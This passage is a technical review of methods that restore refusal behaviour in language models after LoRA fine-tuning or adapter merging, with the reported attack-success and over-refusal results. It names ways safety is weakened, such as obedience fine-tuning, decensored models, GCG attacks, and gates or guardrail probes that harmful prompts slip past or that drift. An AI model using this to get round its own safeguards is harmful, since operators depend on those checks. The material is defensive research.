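### Dropping whole layers

Safe Pruning LoRA, or SPLoRA (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), deletes the adapter's update from some layers and keeps it unchanged in the rest. It measures the distance between each layer's update and its projection onto the subspace, which is the length of the part outside the subspace. It then subtracts the average distance and rescales the result by the spread across layers. This doesn't change the order of the layers, so the method amounts to deleting the update from the ten layers with the largest distances.

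The distance, unlike the cosine, depends on the size of the update. The updates (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same cosine with their projections, but the second is twice as far from its projection. SPLoRA therefore tends to delete large updates, which may also contribute much of the adapter's skill.

Ao and colleagues trained an adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. SPLoRA lowered the attack success rate from 25.3% to 6.9% with little change in summary quality, while Safe LoRA lowered it to 8.6%. On Gemma-7B, SPLoRA lowered the rate from 70.5% to 25.6%, still well above the base model's 9.3%. Replacing the ten Llama adapter layers with their projections gave a rate of 6.7%, about the same as deleting them.

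Deleting more layers did not steadily improve safety. The rate was 7.9% with 5 layers deleted, 6.9% with 10 and 8.6% with 20. Deleting all the adapter's layers would restore the base model, which has a rate of 5.2%. Some of this variation may be chance, but anyone using SPLoRA should test deleting different numbers of layers.

### Shrinking instead of deleting

CSULoRA reduces the part outside the subspace without removing it completely. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, estimate one subspace from D's output directions and another from its input directions. They keep enough directions to account for 95% of D's squared length. With P_L as the output projection and P_R as the input projection, each update splits into four blocks:

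| | Input inside | Input outside |
|---|---|---|
| Output inside | P_L ΔW P_R | P_L ΔW (I − P_R) |
| Output outside | (I − P_L) ΔW P_R | (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R) |

CSULoRA looks for a new update X that stays close to the old one but has less in the three blocks that are partly or wholly outside. It minimises

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²

where the sum covers those three blocks and λ_b is the penalty on block b. The blocks are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up and each can be solved separately. Setting the derivative for one block to zero gives

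X_b − ΔW_b + λ_bX_b = 0

and therefore

X_b = ΔW_b ÷ (1 + λ_b)

The block inside both subspaces has no penalty and stays as it was. For the others, the penalty depends on the block's squared length E_b:

λ_b = E_b ÷ (E_inside + 0.05 E_total)

The blocks that are largest relative to the inside block therefore shrink the most. If the two-weight example had only an inside and an outside part, the penalty would be 0.16 ÷ (0.09 + 0.0125), or about 1.56, and the update would become (0.3, 0.16). An update entirely outside both subspaces has a penalty of 20, so less than 5% of its length remains.

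The new update can have a higher rank than the old one, so CSULoRA finishes by replacing it with the closest matrix of the original rank, which fits in an ordinary adapter file.

To test the method, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 1,000 unsafe examples and 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions. The table gives percentages for attack success and for scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions.

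| Method | Llama-3.2-3B attack success | Llama IFEval | Gemma-3-4B attack success | Gemma IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SPLoRA | 52.3 | 81.2 | 50.2 | 86.8 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models, but on Llama it kept only 60% of the adapter's IFEval gain. The adapter had raised the score from 73.6 to 83.0, and CSULoRA lowered it to 79.2. The other methods ran at their default settings, which may explain some of their failures. The attack success rate was based on matching common refusal phrases, so it doesn't measure how harmful the responses without those phrases were.

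The comparison lacks a simple control, which is to shrink the whole adapter to the length it has after CSULoRA. If that restored as many refusals and kept as much skill, the subspace would be unnecessary.

An outside test, *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller benefits. It applied the methods to adapters from eight professional domains, attached to safety-trained models. Average attack success fell from 54.1% to 43.6% with CSULoRA and to 46.8% with SPLoRA. These adapters were trained only on domain data, whereas Marchenko Breneur and colleagues had mixed in unsafe examples, so the methods may work better against explicitly harmful training.

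Arazzi and colleagues attribute the problem to using the same subspace for every adapter. For each domain, they trained one adapter with safety data and one without. The differences between the paired adapters pointed in almost unrelated directions across domains, with an average cosine of 0.028. This is strong evidence against a single correction direction but weaker evidence against a single subspace, because a subspace can contain many directions at right angles to one another.

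NeWTral trains a network on such pairs to produce a different correction for each adapter. It reduced attack success by 85%, compared with 19% for CSULoRA, but the figures are not directly comparable because NeWTral started from models without safety training. It also needs a separate network for each base model.

### Why the broad subspace is a poor guide to safety

Methods that keep the part of an update inside the alignment subspace assume that alignment directions are safer than others. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They trained each model separately on mathematics and on harmful answers, then projected both updates onto the alignment subspace. For both updates, the share of squared length inside the subspace grew in proportion to its number of directions, as it would with random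 directions. But changes along the main alignment directions had a larger effect than changes along random ones, making the mathematics update more useful and the harmful update more harmful.

They also trained models on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematics skill fell together. When they compared pairs of updates, the useful and harmful ones often overlapped most, although a real safety subspace should appear mainly in the overlap between the harmful and alignment updates.

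Safe LoRA may therefore make a model safer partly by weakening the adapter's overall effect. CSULoRA's Gemma result doesn't fit this explanation well, since attack success fell below the base model's while the adapter kept its skill. One good result on one model is not enough to overturn the broader finding, but it suggests that the method's success depends on the model and the training data.

### Removing the part inside the subspace

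*When Skills Meet Safety* introduced SubSafe-Merge in August 2026. The method derives directions from the narrow difference between the base model and a public copy that no longer refuses. In a control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these directions mattered far more for refusal than for mathematics or general knowledge.

Keeping only the part inside this narrow subspace would destroy most adapters. Those trained on mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law each had an overlap with it of about 0.001, roughly what chance would produce, so Safe LoRA's rule would delete about 99.9% of their squared length. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) similarly reports that projecting a task adapter onto the subspace of a specialised safety adapter severely damaged the task skill.

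SubSafe-Merge therefore projects off the subspace, keeping the part outside:

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λᵢ(I − P)f(τᵢ)

Here f is the operation the merge rule applies to each task vector, such as trimming in TIES. In the two-weight example, projecting onto the subspace leaves (0.3, 0), while SubSafe-Merge leaves (0, 0.4). The broad subspace includes much of what makes the model useful, so an adapter confined to it can still work. The narrow subspace contains mainly directions that affect refusal, and learning a task requires little change in those directions.

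The table shows four merges into Qwen, each with a coefficient of 0.6. A decensored model has been altered to refuse less. The attack success rates are percentages on a static test, a fixed list of 400 harmful requests. The base model's rate was 20%.

| Merged into Qwen | Overlap | Plain merge | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decensored model, same method as the copy behind the subspace | 0.99 | 46 | 18 |
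| Decensored model, another method | 0.32 | 62 | 42 |
| Alpaca instruction adapter | 0.034 | 28 | 29 |
| Model decensored by fine-tuning | 0.001 | 47 | 45 |

In the first merge, projection restored refusals to the base model's level, and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 80%. Projection also brought similar merges back to about the base level, from 31% to 18% on Llama and from 59% to 48% on Mistral.

The unchanged GSM8K score is weak evidence that projection preserves skill. With an overlap of 0.99, almost all of the update lay inside the subspace, so removing that part nearly restored the base model, which also scored 80%. A better test would use an adapter that adds a useful skill and also weakens refusal through changes inside the subspace. The low overlaps of the five skill adapters suggest that projection would leave most of such a skill intact.

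Projection also can't repair weaknesses that the base model already had. An adaptive test on Mistral varied each request in search of a version that would succeed. The attack success rate was 50% for the base model, 68% for the plain merge and 66% after projection.

### When the damage lies outside

The method failed in the last two rows of the table. The Alpaca adapter had a much higher overlap than the skill adapters, but removing 3.4% of its squared length shortened the update by less than 2%. The fine-tuned decensored model was much more dangerous, with an attack success rate of 63% before the merge, yet its overlap was as low as a mathematics adapter's.

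A wider survey of six public decensored versions of Qwen found no overlap score below which a model could be assumed safe. Five had attack success rates between 42% and 68%, with overlaps ranging from 0.001 to 0.99. The sixth, with an overlap of 0.003, was about as safe as the base model. The score therefore detects changes similar to the one used to build the subspace, but it can miss other changes that have the same effect on behaviour.

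*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of safety intact but disrupts later layers that turn this representation into a refusal. An adapter could disrupt these layers without changing the weights along directions in the narrow subspace, although the SubSafe-Merge experiments did not test this.

### When to use projection

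SubSafe-Merge suits an adapter that has a useful skill, measurably weakens refusal and has a clearly raised overlap score. At an overlap of 0.99, leaving the adapter out is simpler, since projection removes nearly all of it. At 0.001, projection has almost nothing to remove. For scores in between, the result at 0.32 suggests that projection partly restores refusal, but the merge may still not meet the limit set for it.

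For a LoRA adapter, the projection changes only the factor B, because (I − P)BA = [(I − P)B]A, so the adapter keeps its rank and file format. In a plain weighted sum, projecting each task adapter gives the same result as projecting their sum. With TIES, the projection should come after trimming, because setting entries to zero can reintroduce a component in the subspace that the projection removed.

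If refusal drops but the overlap is low, CSULoRA is more promising, provided a matching pretrained checkpoint exists. The developer should compare it with lowering the adapter's merge coefficient, which needs no second model. In the experiments, Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and CSULoRA repaired one adapter at a time, so the full merge still needs its own safety test.

Developers who train their own adapters can add a constraint during training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested one such method, SaLoRA, on a Llama model with three billion weights. After SaLoRA training on harmless data, the model refused 99% of harmful requests, compared with 95% after ordinary LoRA training and 82% before training. SaLoRA offers little protection against contaminated data. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, attacks succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on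 Qwen.

All of these safety tests are still needed when an adapter's overlap score is low, especially if the score comes from early in training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can begin at right angles to the safety directions and then curve towards them. In its theory, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. If that holds, an adapter checked a tenth of the way through training would show only one ten-thousandth of the eventual loss.

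## Adding a safe model or a safety adapter to the merge

Removing the harmful part of a task adapter works only if the developer can find that part. When refusal drops but the adapter barely overlaps with the safety subspace, the developer can instead add refusal behaviour from another source. The easiest source is the base model, which the developer already has. Other methods need an unsafe copy of the model, a safety adapter or a classifier that recognises harmful requests.

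### Averaging with the base model

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged a model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_tuned

This method needs no safety data or third model. With LoRA, it is the same as applying the task adapter with a merge coefficient of λ, so a developer can try it by changing one number.

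Farn and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for reasoning, medical advice, coding and tool use on three models, with three random seeds each. They tried λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value that scored best on held-out task examples. The table gives some of the results, with attack success rates on HEx-PHI. The medical score, multiplied here by 100, measures similarity to a doctor's answer.

| Model and task | Task: base | Task: tuned | Task: averaged | Attack success: base | Attack success: tuned | Attack success: averaged |
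|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 52.7 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 9.1 | 12.4 | 11.1 |

In these four cases, averaging kept almost all the task skill and undid 39% to 92% of the increase in attack success. It also restored most of the Llama model's lost ability to follow detailed instructions. This suggests that many adapters are stronger than their task requires, so a developer should try lowering the coefficient before using a more complex method.

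They chose λ using only task scores, which is the study's weak point. On the medical task, Llama's attack success rate was 4.1% with plain averaging but 24.3% with SLERP, although the two methods usually give similar models. The most likely explanation is that the search produced different values of λ for the two methods. A developer should therefore include a safety limit in the search. Averaging also tends to bring refusal back towards the base model's level, so it is a poor remedy for a base model that refuses too little.

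### Adding a safety vector

A safety vector is the difference between the weights of a safe model and an unsafe copy of it. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced an early method of this kind, called RESTA. They made the unsafe copy by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, then added half of the difference to the fine-tuned model:

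θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γ(θ_base − θ_unsafe), with γ = 0.5

RESTA models fine-tuning as a useful change plus a step of unknown size λ away from safety. Adding the safety vector with γ = λ would cancel that step exactly. A smaller γ leaves some of the damage, and a larger one makes the model more cautious than it was before fine-tuning. This assumes that the damage lies along the safety vector, which is doubtful for adapters that weaken refusal without overlapping the safety subspace.

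With LoRA, the unsafe copy is an adapter, and RESTA subtracts it. To do this by hand, one reverses the sign of either A or B, but not both, because (−B)(−A) = BA.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on English, Chinese and Hindi instructions, code and mathematics. On three sets of harmful questions, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% for full fine-tuning. Results on their own test, CatQA, improved similarly, but they used 100 of its 550 questions to build the safety vector, so the other three sets are better evidence.

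They also reported that the models kept most of their task performance. A later replication in *SafeMERGE* found the opposite. Fine-tuning had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on PubMedQA, a medical question set, from 55.2% to 72.6%, but RESTA lowered it to 57.1%, keeping only 11% of the gain. On Qwen-2.5, RESTA kept only 8% of the gain on GSM8K. The replication built its unsafe adapters from different and more extensive harmful data because the original data was unavailable. This may have produced a longer vector, in which case γ = 0.5 would have been too large. A coefficient chosen for one safety vector therefore cannot simply be reused with another.

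MergeAlign avoids making an unsafe model. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, started from three public models: a pretrained model θ, a domain expert made from it, and an aligned version, also made from it. They added both differences to the pretrained weights:

θ_merged = θ + τ_domain + τ_aligned

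Since θ + τ_aligned is the aligned model, this is the same as adding the domain update to the aligned model. MergeAlign therefore suits an update trained on the pretrained version. If the adapter's base model is already aligned, its weights contain τ_aligned, and merging would add that vector a second time.

The experts were Llama-3-8B models fully fine-tuned for medicine and finance. The table gives average scores on five tests in each domain and the percentage of safe responses to 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

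| Model | Medical score | Medical: safe responses | Finance score | Finance: safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 61.4 | 67.8 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Aligned model | 58.1 | 99.3 | 70.8 | 99.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 99.7 |

On a second set of 659 hostile prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 30% to 98% for medicine and from 53% to 98% for finance. Training the medical expert to prefer safe and helpful answers gave 81% safe responses on BeaverTails with LoRA and 90% with full fine-tuning. Merging took three to four minutes on one GPU.

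The merge kept 89% of the finance expert's average gain over the aligned model, but only 45% of the gain on questions about financial reports and 6% on finding names in text. A large improvement in classifying the sentiment of financial phrases kept the average high.

With Qwen-2.5 models, MergeAlign made the coding expert safer with little loss of coding skill, but it made the mathematics expert worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Applying DARE to the updates before merging improved the mathematics and safety scores but did not solve the problem.

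### Merging in a safety adapter

A developer with a small set of harmful requests and suitable refusals can train a safety adapter and merge it with the task adapter. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, combined the two as

W = W₀ + (1 − λ)ΔW_task + λΔW_safety

They combined the adapters by concatenation, which places the two B matrices side by side and the two A matrices one above the other. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives exactly the weighted sum of the two adapters' updates, with none of the cross terms that come from averaging A and B separately. Two adapters of rank 8 become one of rank 16.

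The experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task adapter was trained on 30 examples that taught the model to call itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", a known way of weakening refusals. The safety adapter was trained on 10 to 30 harmful requests paired with refusals. GPT-4 graded the responses to HEx-PHI, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that received the worst grade.

| Safety weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
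|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness rate (%) | 44.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 2.0 |

Most of the improvement came between 0.3 and 0.4, but at 0.4 the model also refused many harmless requests that sounded harmful. Gudipudi and colleagues considered 0.3 more balanced, but at that setting the model still gave the worst kind of answer to a third of harmful requests, which is hardly safe. Values between 0.3 and 0.4 are worth testing, because a search in steps of 0.1 could easily miss the best setting.

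The results don't show how much the safety adapter contributed, because raising λ also weakens the task adapter. At λ = 0.4 the task adapter, which was trained for obedience, is applied at 60% strength, and Farn and colleagues found that weakening an adapter can restore many refusals without any safety adapter. Running the task adapter alone at 60% strength would separate the two effects. The task adapter also had no real skill to lose, so the unchanged summarisation scores on 64 articles are weak evidence that a useful adapter would keep its skill after merging.

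When Gudipudi and colleagues trained the safety adapter on examples containing only flat refusals, the merged model refused more ordinary requests and lost general knowledge. Adding softer refusals, which explain the problem conversationally, reduced both effects. General knowledge also suffered when they kept the task weight at 1 and raised the safety weight, so they made the weights sum to 1.

For MergeAlign, by contrast, Thakkar and colleagues found that coefficients of 1 for both updates worked best. The difference probably comes from what the updates contain. In MergeAlign, a coefficient of 1 on the alignment vector reproduces the aligned model, and anything lower leaves the alignment incomplete. A safety adapter for an already aligned model has no such natural setting, because its best strength depends on how long it was trained and how much of the model's refusal behaviour the task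 adapter removed.

### Blending only the layers that fail a test

*SafeMERGE* adds a safety adapter only where the task adapter seems to have moved away from alignment. It needs the aligned model, the pretrained version and a LoRA safety adapter. It applies Safe LoRA's cosine test to each adapted matrix and leaves the task update alone if the cosine is at least τ. Otherwise, it replaces the update with

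αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safety

Suppose τ = 0.7, α = 0.8 and three matrices have cosines of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.60. The first two matrices keep the full task update, and the third gets a blend of 80% of the task update and 20% of the safety update. Raising τ to 0.75 would also blend the second matrix, and setting τ to 1 would blend practically every matrix.

The experiments adapted the two matrices in each Transformer layer that compute attention queries and values, for a total of 64 in each Llama model and 56 in each Qwen model. With the chosen thresholds, SafeMERGE blended 28 matrices in Llama-2, 29 in Llama-3.1 and 34 in each Qwen model. The safety adapters were trained on 100 to 2,500 public examples, and using more examples did not always improve safety. For Qwen-2, harmful responses on the DirectHarm test fell to 6.8% with 500 examples but only to 9.2% with 2,500.

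The table gives GSM8K accuracy and the percentage of harmful responses on DirectHarm for adapters trained on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: tuned | GSM8K: SafeMERGE | Harmful: base | Harmful: tuned | Harmful: SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
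| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

Three of the four merged models gave fewer harmful responses than their base models. This is plausible because the safety adapters alone already improved on the base models, whereas projection and averaging add no new safety training. The results on PubMedQA and three sets of telecommunications questions were similar. A second classifier agreed with the first about which methods were safer.

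As expected, a higher τ made the models safer but less accurate. Blending as few as eight matrices removed much of the harm. The best thresholds were about 0.65 to 0.75, and the best weights gave the safety adapter 10 to 40% of each blend. DARE matched the plain weighted sum. TIES usually moved the model back towards the base, and with Qwen-2.5 on GSM8K it kept only 9% of the task gain. The plain sum is therefore the best starting point here too.

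The ablations do not show whether the cosine test picks the right matrices. SafeMERGE compared it with a test based on Euclidean distance, which lowered Llama-3.1's GSM8K accuracy to 42.1%, over 30 points below the base model. Blending should leave much of the task update in place, so the drop may not be due to the choice of matrices alone. A more informative control would blend 29 matrices picked at random. This control matters because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the alignment subspace does not separate safe changes from harmful ones. If random matrices worked as well, developers would not need the pretrained model or the cosine test.

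Developers who train their own task adapter can more simply mix safety examples into its training data. In SafeMERGE's comparison, adding 2,500 examples gave Llama-3.1 a GSM8K score of 77.4% and a harmful response rate of 12.5%. Both results are slightly worse than SafeMERGE's, but this approach needs no merge. A separate safety adapter, however, can be reused to repair many task adapters for the same base model.

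### Over-refusal and the choice of coefficient

A safety coefficient that is too large makes a model refuse harmless requests, much as the oversized refusal update did in the merges by Choudhary and colleagues. The evaluations of SafeMERGE, MergeAlign, RESTA and Farn and colleagues' averaging include harmfulness and task scores but no over-refusal rate. Some of their safety gains may therefore have come from refusing more requests of all kinds, so a developer who copies their coefficients has to measure over-refusal separately.

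In an invented example, the base model refuses 92% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones that sound harmful, and scores 50% on the task. To choose the safety adapter's coefficient, the developer varies it while keeping the task adapter's coefficient fixed.

| Safety coefficient | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 3 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 3 | 68 |
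| 0.4 | 91 | 5 | 67 |
| 0.6 | 95 | 8 | 66 |
| 0.8 | 99 | 17 | 65 |
| 1.0 | 99 | 31 | 60 |

The developer decided beforehand that the merged model must refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at most 6% of harmless ones. No row meets both limits. With a coefficient of 0.4 the model refuses too few harmful requests, and with 0.6 it refuses too many harmless ones, so the developer next tests 0.5. Suppose the model then refuses 94% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones, and scores 67% on the task. This meets both limits and keeps 17 of the task adapter's 18 points of improvement. If no value between 0.4 and 0.6 had passed, the developer could have lowered the task adapter's coefficient or trained the safety adapter on softer refusals.

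Selecting by the average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the task score would have given 0.8, because that average ignores over-refusal. Whether 0.8 is worse than 0.5 depends on what users ask. If 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful and 200 are harmless but sound harmful, moving from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents half a harmful answer on average and refuses 22 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile for a chemistry assistant, where one harmful answer could be very serious, but not for a writing assistant.

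### Letting a gate set the strength

A merged safety adapter acts on every request, whether it is harmful or not. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the adapter separate and uses a gate, a small network that reads the model's activations and decides how strongly to apply it. Each adapted matrix computes

h′ = (W + g(x)ΔW)h

where h is the matrix's input, x is the user's prompt and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the model behaves exactly like the base model, and at 1 the safety adapter has its full effect. The gate averages activations from three middle and later layers. It calculates one score before the model answers and keeps it for the whole response.

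CLEAR trains the gate and the adapter together on about 262,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful. The adapter learns only from the harmful prompts, paired with safe responses. The gate learns to label prompts as harmful or harmless, with extra weight on disguised harmful requests and on harmless ones that look suspicious. A further penalty applies to each pair of a harmful prompt u and a harmless prompt s:

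max{0, m − (g_u − g_s)}

With m = 0.7, a value used in one of the Gemma experiments, scores of 0.6 and 0.3 give a penalty of 0.4. The penalty is zero when the scores are at least 0.7 apart. Removing the pair penalty and the extra weighting raised Gemma's attack success rate from 0 to 3.25% and its over-refusal from 9.6% to 14.4%.

The table compares CLEAR with full fine-tuning and an ordinary LoRA adapter, all trained on the same data. HarmBench measures attack success, and XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, measures over-refusal. MMLU tests general knowledge.

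| Model | Method | Attack success | Over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Base model | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 2.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| | LoRA, always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| | CLEAR | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Base model | 9.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 5.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| | LoRA, always on | 1.0 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
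| | CLEAR | 0.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

On Llama, CLEAR nearly eliminated successful attacks and kept most of the mathematical skill that the always-on adapter lost. On Gemma, CLEAR doubled over-refusal, while the always-on adapter barely changed it. On four Qwen2.5 models, CLEAR cut attack success to 2% or less with almost no loss in mathematics or general knowledge.

However, the gate seems to turn the adapter on and off less completely than its design suggests. GSM8K and MMLU consist of harmless mathematics and exam questions, so if the gate had scored them near zero, the results would have barely changed. Instead, Llama lost three points on MMLU, slightly more than with the always-on adapter, and Gemma lost five on GSM8K. For the Qwen models, the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts differed by only 0.07 to 0.24. The adapter may therefore have been partly active on most prompts.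 Running it at a constant strength equal to the gate's average score would show how much the gate adds.

### What a gate costs and how it fails

CLEAR needs more computation to run than a permanent merge because it processes each prompt twice, first with the safety adapter off to get the score and then with the adapter set to that score. The extra pass adds little computation for a short question with a long answer, but it could add a lot for a short answer about a long document. Training on one GPU took just over five hours for Llama, compared with three hours and 18 minutes for ordinary LoRA. The gate is small, with about 2.1 million weights for Llama and 0.66 million for Gemma.

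Long conversations could require even more computation. A model normally stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for text it has already read. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) notes that ordinary LoRA adapters cannot reuse the results stored by the base model or by another adapter, so switching adapters means processing the whole context again. CLEAR would have the same problem if the score changed between messages. The paper's framework avoids this with a type of LoRA that applies only to tokens after a special sequence, which lets it switch on a safety adapter partway through a response.

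A gate also introduces a new way to fail, because a harmful prompt with a low score bypasses the safety adapter. Suppose a model with a task adapter complies with 40% of harmful requests when the safety adapter is off and 1% when it is fully on. If the gate misses a tenth of harmful prompts, the attack success rate is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9%. An attacker who learns which prompts the gate misses would succeed 40% of the time. A merged model avoids this problem because it has no gate, but it can still fail on prompts that its safety adapter never learned to refuse.

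*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025), which uses a similar design, adds a small constant ε to the gate's score so that the safety adapter never switches off completely. With ε = 0.2, a harmful prompt scored at 0.05 would still get a quarter of the adapter's strength. Harmless prompts would also get at least a fifth, which would bring back some of the drawbacks of a permanent merge.

CLEAR can also miss danger that appears only after the response begins, since it never updates the score. *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that take images as well as text, checks for risk before each new token. When it detects danger, it switches on a LoRA adapter for that token and several that follow. It can therefore react to a response that turns harmful partway through, but it has to run a detector throughout.

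The biggest uncertainty for someone combining adapters is what happens to the gate when a task adapter is present. The CLEAR experiments used models without one. With both, the calculation would be

h′ = (W + ΔW_task + g(x)ΔW_safety)h

and the task adapter would change the activations that the gate reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this problem in safety probes, which are small classifiers that read activations and raise an alarm above a fixed threshold. After LoRA training changed the model underneath, the probes' false-alarm rates could drift far from their targets. The error was largest after only 25 training steps, and safety-trained adapters caused more damage than a general one.

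AUC mostly misses this drift because it depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, and the ranking can stay good while all the scores shift. A check based on AUC flagged only 4% of the damaged cases, while a check that estimated the false-alarm rate directly flagged 96%. After adding a task adapter, a developer should therefore look at the gate's scores on fresh harmless and harmful prompts.

CLEAR could be adapted to avoid this problem. Its first pass already runs with the safety adapter off, so the developer could switch off the task adapter for that pass too. The gate would then receive the same kind of activations as in training. This works only if the task adapter is still separate, which is a good reason not to merge it permanently into a model that uses a gate.

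### A permanent change that depends on the input

SPECTRA, published in November 2026, tries to get the selectivity of a gate without its running cost. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, calculate a refusal direction r by subtracting the base model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. They then change the fine-tuned model's weights to

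W′ = W + αrrᵀΠW

Here Π projects onto the output directions that are most active when the model processes harmful requests. An input x that normally gives h = Wx now gives h + α(rᵀΠh)r. The amount of refusal added depends on how much of h lies in those directions, so it should be small for harmless requests. The method needs the base model and sets of harmful and harmless prompts but no further training.

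The formula also implies that SPECTRA cannot restore a refusal component that fine-tuning has removed from h, because it only multiplies what is already there. If that component has become negative, multiplying it pushes the model further from refusal.

Chhabra and colleagues tested a simpler version, without Π, on a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. It cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request, from 31% to 4%. The medical model had already refused every ordinary harmful request in the test, so this result shows better resistance to attack, not a recovery of lost refusals. Chhabra and colleagues report that the full method improved refusal on several models with a negligible change in over-refusal. A developer who has no safety adapter could try the full method after lowering the task coefficient, if the fine-tuned model still has some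 tendency to refuse.

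## Combining bias-mitigation adapters with a task adapter

Developers use a debiasing adapter to reduce the influence of a protected attribute, such as gender, on a model's output. Like a safety adapter, it can lose its effect when combined with a task adapter, because learning a task may bring the bias back. Most experiments on this problem used encoders such as BERT, which turn text into vectors for a classifier and don't generate text.

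### Training a debiasing adapter

One training method is counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps words for one group with words for another. For example, "The doctor finished his shift" also appears as "The doctor finished her shift". Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, swapped 193 pairs of words, such as "actor" and "actress", in text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. With the original sentences included, the corpus had about 105 million sentences. They trained a bottleneck adapter in BERT to predict hidden words in this corpus. Because "his" and "her" appear equally often after "the doctor finished", the adapter learns to give them similar probabilities. The adapter reduces 768 numbers to 48 in each of 12 layers, so it has about 0.9 million weights, less than 1% of BERT's 110 million. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python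 package, includes an implementation.

The method can overcorrect. Holtermann, Lauscher and Ponzetto (2022), in *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation*, trained similar adapters by swapping words such as "Muslim" and "Christian". When the training data contained only sentences with such words, the measured bias reversed direction. Keeping neutral sentences in the data is therefore safer.

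The other method uses an adversary, a small classifier that tries to predict the protected attribute from the model's vector z. It needs texts labelled with that attribute. The adversary's loss is the cross-entropy

L_b = −log p

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the adversary can only guess between two labels, p is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. The adversary's weights change to lower this loss. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the training signal by −γ before it reaches the adapter, so the adapter's weights change to raise it.

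The two methods reduce different kinds of bias. Swapping words changes what the model associates with the people a text mentions. Adversarial training removes information about whichever attribute the labels describe, often the writer's gender or age. An adapter that reduces one kind of bias may do little to reduce the other.

### Stacking the task adapter on top

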